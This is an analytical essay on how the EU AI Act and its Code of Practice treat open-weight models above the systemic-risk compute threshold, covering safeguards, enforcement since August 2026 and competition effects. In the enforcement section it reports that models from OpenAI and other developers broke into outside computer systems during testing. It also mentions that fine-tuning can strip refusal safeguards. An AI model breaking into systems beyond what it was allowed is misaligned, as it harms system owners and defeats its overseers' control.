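Evaluation is the easiest of the four obligations for an open-weight provider, because the provider can do it before release and outsiders can repeat it afterwards. The others depend more on control over the model. A company that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, block users, add filters or switch the model off, but a provider that has published the weights can't do any of this to copies on other people's machines.

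The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers open-weight models above the systemic-risk threshold in its safety and security chapter. It adapts several commitments to how a provider releases a model, but has no separate rules for open-weight models.

The Code requires providers who sign it to monitor a model after release, and it lists methods that don't require access to users' conversations. Providers can collect reports from users and downstream companies, pay people who find faults, and search code repositories, known malware, forums and social media for signs of misuse. Incident reporting relies on similar sources. An open-weight provider would probably learn of a serious incident from the press or the police, often too late to prevent a second one, and might never learn of misuse that is kept secret.

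Under the Code, if a model's risks become unacceptable, the provider should restrict, withdraw or recall it, or add safeguards. An open-weight provider can remove the files from its own page, ask hosting platforms to do the same and change the licence for future downloads. These steps may keep the model out of commercial products, whose makers have reason to obey the law, but they would do little to stop a criminal who already has a copy.

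Under the Code's cybersecurity commitment, signatories must protect a model's weights against theft until they publish or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, since thieves would gain little from stealing it. Before publication, though, a leading open-weight model needs the same protection as a closed model, because theft would take away the developer's choice of whether and when to release it.

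The most demanding commitment is that safeguards must be robust enough for the way the provider releases the model, including against fine-tuning attacks, which the Code names explicitly. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a weak safeguard by this standard, because others can easily undo it. The Code also suggests removing dangerous material from the training data and staging the release, for example by offering the model through an interface first and publishing the weights later. An open-weight provider therefore has to do most of the work before release. Neither the Act nor the Code bans releasing the weights of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, but a provider that found a serious risk and had no lasting safeguard against it would find it hard to justify publishing them.

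Signing the Code is optional, and Meta declined in July 2025. The European Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### The case for ending the exemption

The strongest reason for treating these models differently is that publishing weights cannot be undone. If a developer discovers after release that its model can help with a cyberattack, it can correct a closed model the same day, but it cannot correct open weights that others have already downloaded. The risk can also grow after release, as people combine old weights with better tools or fine-tune them on specialised data. The rule for modifiers rarely applies to people who remove the safeguards.

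The transparency argument for the exemption is also weaker above the systemic-risk threshold. Public weights don't show whether anyone studied the model before release. A volunteer or academic may test it thoroughly a month later, but by then the weights are already in circulation.

Defenders of open models reply that the risk of a release should be measured against what people can already get. They argue that if a comparable model is available for download, withholding another prevents little harm and deprives researchers and small companies of a useful tool. The Code's cybersecurity exemption reflects this reasoning. The Code also allows providers to evaluate a model less extensively if they can show it is as safe as one they have already assessed.

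The reply is persuasive for a model less capable than the best open-weight models, but much less so for a more capable one, since nothing comparable is available yet. Accepting it repeatedly would also allow a series of releases whose small added risks accumulate into a large one. And it is a better argument for accepting a particular release than for skipping the check, because comparing a new model with those already available takes an evaluation, which Article 55 requires.

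The Act instead compares a model with the most advanced models, whether open or closed. A model could be well behind the best closed ones, and so have a good case for an exception, while still being the most capable model that anyone can download and modify. The Commission has some room to correct for this, because a recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's reproduction of the Act, allows thresholds to take account of how a provider places a model on the market. The 10^25 figure applies regardless of how a model is released.

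### Testing the threshold

The main advantage of a threshold based on computation is that a developer can calculate whether a model will exceed it before training begins. However, the threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways.

As computing power becomes cheaper, more models cross the fixed threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations used in training. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission still expected the systemic-risk rules to concern only a handful of companies. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training of large models, had counted more than 30 models above the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens more would probably cross it within months. Many of these will be well behind the leading models when they are released, and their providers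 must notify the Commission and then either comply or obtain an exception.

Better algorithms have the reverse effect, since they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest open-weight models of its time, yet its estimated computation was a third of the threshold. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, adds to the problem because the Commission does not count the computation that trained the large model toward the small model's total. A distilled model can therefore be much more capable than one would expect from its total.

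Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem and worsen the second. If the EU raised it to 10^26, for example, the presumption would no longer cover Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, or any newer model that used the same amount of computation with better algorithms, however capable. The Commission would then have to show in each case that a model had high-impact capabilities, which the presumption now makes unnecessary.

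France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about the risks of AI, also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. A higher threshold need not weaken the rules if capability tests catch the efficient models that fall below it.

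Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when that is necessary to reflect the state of the art, so Parliament and Council don't have to reopen the Act. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed the threshold review among that year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. That order is unfortunate because the criteria, not the threshold, would catch a strong model trained with little computation. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update. The threshold in the official text of 27 July 2026 was still 10^25.

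### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, access a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is the same as for wrongly claiming the exemption. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

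The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Limited staffing may be another reason for restraint. Stan reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies.

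Open weights let the AI Office download and test a model without asking anyone, but it still needs the provider's help to learn about the training data or unpublished test results. A recall order, however, would affect only the copies that the provider or a cooperative platform controls.

Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest example of an open-weight model above the threshold, but Meta does not yet have to meet the systemic-risk duties for it because the deadline for older models is August 2027. The Commission treats later versions that the same provider develops from the same initial training run as the same model, so the later deadline could also cover updates. It does not cover a model from a new training run, such as one first released in 2026.

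Within weeks, the Commission took its first formal step by sending information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 26 August 2026). The requests followed incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers broke into outside computer systems during testing. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) notes that such requests precede any decision on a formal investigation and that the Commission did not name the recipients.

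Accounts differ on which companies had to answer which questions. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by Euractiv, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, and selected developers of the most advanced models received questions about security. The security questions covered protection against theft of the model, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of use after release. An open-weight provider could easily answer the question about evaluators. On theft and monitoring, it could describe little beyond what it did before publication and which public sources it watches now.

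The Commission has announced no penalty or recall against an open-weight provider. The AI Office has been watching DeepSeek closely over risks of government surveillance, military use and misuse, according to an internal document described in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*, but this monitoring is not a legal finding that any DeepSeek model poses systemic risk. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public. Outsiders can estimate which open-weight models are above the 10^25 threshold, but they cannot check whether the Commission has accepted an exception or designated a model below it.

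## Whether the rules favour closed incumbents

Providers that have published a model's weights have a harder time meeting the duties for systemic-risk models than closed companies do, so the Act could help companies that keep their weights private. Brookings warned in 2022 that rules for open models might concentrate power in large technology companies, and the 2023 position paper defended open development as a source of competition.

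Economists call the mechanism raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant firm can profit by making its competitors' work more expensive, even if its own costs rise too. Predatory pricing requires a firm to sell at a loss until others give up, whereas this strategy can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves. Salop and Scheffman list regulation among the methods and write that a compulsory product standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

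In their model, a dominant firm sets the price and many small rivals decide how much to sell at it. If a rule raises the rivals' marginal cost, meaning the cost of supplying one more unit, they sell less and the price goes up. With the dominant firm's output held constant, the price rises by

Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

where ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost, and s and d are the amounts by which the rivals' supply rises and customers' demand falls when the price goes up by one euro. The dominant firm is sure to profit if Δp is larger than the increase in its own average cost. Suppose a rule adds €10 to the rivals' marginal cost and s equals d. The price then rises by €5, and the dominant firm gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than that.

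This suggests three questions about the AI Act. Do the duties cost open developers more per unit of revenue than closed ones? Do closed companies gain customers as a result? Did those companies seek the rule? The third question is about intent rather than effects, and it needs a separate answer because a company can benefit from a law it opposed or lobby for one that doesn't help it. There is reasonable evidence on costs, some on lobbying and very little on customers.

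### What the duties cost open developers

The main reason to expect a bias towards large companies is that compliance costs are mostly fixed. Technical documentation takes about as much work for a model that earns nothing as for one that earns a billion euros. Yew and colleagues point out that developers must also work out what the law requires, which may take legal expertise. A volunteer project without a lawyer has to do this even if it turns out to be exempt. Automated compliance checkers now offer a cheaper way to find out, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026).

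Two estimates that Yew and colleagues cite, a compliance cost of up to €400,000 and a 17% increase in development costs, are poor guides to the cost for model providers. The €400,000 is an estimate for certain types of AI systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study, and the Commission's proposal of that year contained no duties for general-purpose models.

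A more relevant estimate comes from a think tank that wanted stricter rules. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced Article 28b, the demanding set of duties in Parliament's draft:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
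| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

For a model of 10^24 FLOP, the think tank assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would spend three months on evaluations, and that an outside evaluation would cost about €100,000. Both costs would be higher for larger models. Documentation and a quality management system would cost a flat €360,000.

Training compute grows a hundredfold from the top of the table to the bottom, but compliance costs grow by only about 70%, which favours large developers. The table also understates the burden on small developers, because it compares costs with investment rather than revenue, and the investment is that of a large company. It includes buying the chips outright and €41 million in wages, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. Without the wages, compliance costs at 10^24 FLOP are over 4% of investment. For a model of 10^23 FLOP,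 hardware and energy would scale down to about €1.9 million, and the €360,000 for documentation and quality management would be nearly a fifth of that. These figures suggest that EleutherAI and its co-signatories had good reason to object to the quality management system.

The adopted Act is much cheaper for small developers. It doesn't require a quality management system, which accounts for about €330,000 of the €360,000 estimate, and it requires evaluations only for systemic-risk models. The remaining item in the estimate is technical documentation, for which The Future Society used the Commission's figure of €20,000 to €30,000 for a high-risk system. The open-source exemption removes this duty. Open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The Future Society didn't estimate the cost of either, though the summary should be easier for a project that already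 publishes its data.

Below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, a closed developer has more obligations than an open-source developer with a similar model. Compliance cost as a share of revenue is a poor measure of the burden on developers with no revenue. A more practical test is whether the remaining obligations would stop someone from releasing a model. Having to write a copyright policy and a summary of the training content probably would not stop a group that managed to organise a training run of 10^23 FLOP.

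Above the threshold, open-weight developers probably pay more than closed ones. De Gregorio argues that requirements to monitor or control a model after release disproportionately burden open-weight developers, "implicitly favouring closed models". He was writing about a draft of the Code of Practice, and his example was a Californian liability bill, but his argument still holds for the final Code's requirement for robust safeguards. A closed company can meet that requirement more cheaply with the filters and account bans it already has. The requirement therefore comes close to the product standard that Salop and Scheffman described. Open-weight developers do save some money on cybersecurity. The Future Society's figures cover neither the extra cost nor the saving.

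Few developers who face this burden are small. Training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission, and Meta, the provider of Llama 3.1 405B, is one of the largest companies in the world. Unequal costs can also be justified if the risks are unequal. Salop and Scheffman treat harm to consumers as a separate condition from injury to competitors. A duty that prevents serious misuse could hurt open-weight developers while benefiting the public.

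Among companies that release weights, the exemption can even favour large ones over small ones. It does not cover monetised models. A company that sells a premium model can still use the exemption for a small model it gives away, but a start-up that charges businesses for its only model cannot, although the start-up may need the exemption more.

### Whether closed companies gain customers

Most of the Act's duties barely change marginal cost, unlike the costs in Salop and Scheffman's model, because a developer writes the documentation once per model, however many people use it. The price of an openly released model is also usually zero both before and after the duties apply. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. Higher fixed costs can still help a dominant firm if they cause rivals to leave the market or never enter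 it. Evidence that the Act favours closed incumbents would therefore be open models that developers withdrew or held back because of it, followed by users moving to closed ones.

The clearest example of a withdrawal is Stability AI's removal of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two of its open-weight image models, from Hugging Face. In a notice that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote, the company said it was consolidating its range of models and wanted to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act in 2026".

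Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. The date in the notice makes this harder to judge, because providers of older general-purpose models have until August 2027 to meet Article 53. The transparency rules began to apply in August 2026, including a duty to mark AI-generated images in machine-readable form, with a few months' grace for generative systems already on the market. If Stability AI had that duty in mind, the open-source exemption would not have helped, because it does not cover transparency. The withdrawal is evidence that the Act can lead developers to withdraw old open models, but it does not show that closed companies gained, since users could have moved to a newer open model or kept the copies they had.

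*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* reports that Meta also declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. This is consistent with its decision not to license its image-reading Llama models to EU developers. But "regulatory uncertainty" can refer to data protection law as much as to the AI Act. Meta's move to a closed model in 2026 is even harder to use as evidence against the Act, because commercial reasons that apply everywhere could explain some or all of that decision.

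A formal model helps to show how much influence to expect. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, treat openness as a scale, ω, from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open). One company develops a general model, a second adapts it to a particular use, and they share the revenue. The developer's payoff is

α₁(εω + δ(1 − ω)) − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

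where α₀ is the model's performance at release and α₁ its performance after adaptation, which also stands for revenue. The developer can negotiate a share δ of that revenue, gains ε in reputation from being open, and pays c to host the model. The last term, p, is the cost of regulation. The developer pays it only if ω is below the level of openness that the law requires for an exemption, so the exemption amounts to a reward of p for being open enough.

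In Qiu and colleagues' economic model, developers tend to close their AI models as performance improves, even without regulation, because a strong model can earn enough from subscriptions and licences without outside help. An exemption changes that decision only if p exceeds what the developer would give up by opening the model. If p is mainly €20,000 to €30,000 in documentation costs, it will rarely matter to a company with a commercially valuable model. Open models above the EU's threshold get no exemption. But the analysis includes only one general-purpose developer, so it cannot show customers moving from an open rival to a closed one.

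Popularity is a rougher test, since Europeans would be using few open models if the Act had shut them out of Europe. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Chinese developers dominate the open-weight category, and Alibaba's Qwen models were among the most downloaded on Hugging Face in January 2026. These observations show that open-weight models were thriving worldwide five months after the Act's duties for new models began to apply, but they would look much the same if European use had stalled.

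European download figures would be better evidence of access, but they would not show that the models comply, because anyone can download a model whose provider has no copyright policy. Enforcement is new, so it is too early to say whether it will send customers to closed companies.

### What the companies asked for

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the company's lobbying in Brussels, drawing on European Commission documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. OpenAI staff first met Commission officials in June 2022, worried that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September, the company sent a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself. It opposed an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images could pass for human work,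 and asked to be allowed to make quick safety updates without a lengthy official assessment.

Parliament's June 2023 text did not contain the amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. As with Mistral's lobbying, the sequence of events does not prove that lobbying caused the outcome.

These requests would have lowered OpenAI's own costs, and none was for heavier duties on open models. However, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in May 2023 that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Licensing is an obvious way to raise rivals' costs, so the suspicion about OpenAI has some basis, but the EU did not adopt a licensing scheme.

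Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes what other companies wanted during the trilogues. Google argued in September 2023 that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. In October, when negotiators considered a special tier for the most capable models, Google asked them to reject it. Microsoft wanted the rules to apply only to those models. It also wanted to remove Parliament's references to independent experts, which had worried the position paper's signatories too. Meta sent member states a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

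These requests show little sign of a plan to burden open rivals. Microsoft's version would have exempted almost every small open developer and left OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion, among the few companies under the rules. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed a proposal to require disclosure of copyrighted training data. The training-data summary, one of the two duties that open-source providers still have under the exemption, grew out of that proposal.

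Google, Microsoft and OpenAI tried to shift compliance costs, mostly onto their customers. They argued that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that apply AI to high-risk uses, not on the often larger companies that build general-purpose systems. This would also have benefited open-weight developers.

The public record of lobbying is incomplete. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society. Freedom of information requests can obtain the Commission's records of such meetings but not the records of individual members of Parliament, so a company could have asked for tougher rules on open models without leaving a public trace. The documents that became public show large companies seeking lighter rules for themselves.

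Companies' decisions on whether to sign the Code of Practice also don't split neatly between open and closed developers. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed it, but so did Mistral. Meta refused, but its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected to the Code's reach rather than to any advantage for closed models. He said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

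A dispute in the United States in July 2026 shows more recently how these companies regard open weights. Kimi K3 had come close to the leading American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It argued that open weights strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier, but conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them. It did not mention the AI Act. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed the letter, including Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

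OpenAI and Google added their signatures to the letter over the first weekend, although both mostly sell closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that a company's source of income helps to predict its position; Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips when there are more models. By that logic, OpenAI and Google would not have signed. Their signatures are weak evidence against the idea that all closed companies want restrictions on open models, because a company gives up almost nothing by signing a letter.

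Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed that they strengthen competition for at least some uses. But he rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

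Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. These proposals fit both a concern for safety and Anthropic's commercial interests. Limits on distillation would make it more expensive for open-weight developers to catch up, and a company that can still change its model after release would pass a safety test more easily. But the tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models, and Amodei opposed the ban on Chinese models that would have protected American companies from competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies.

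Amodei's testing proposal resembles Article 55, which also applies to both open and closed models above a certain level of capability. He made the proposal more than two years after the EU adopted that article, so it cannot explain why the EU adopted it.
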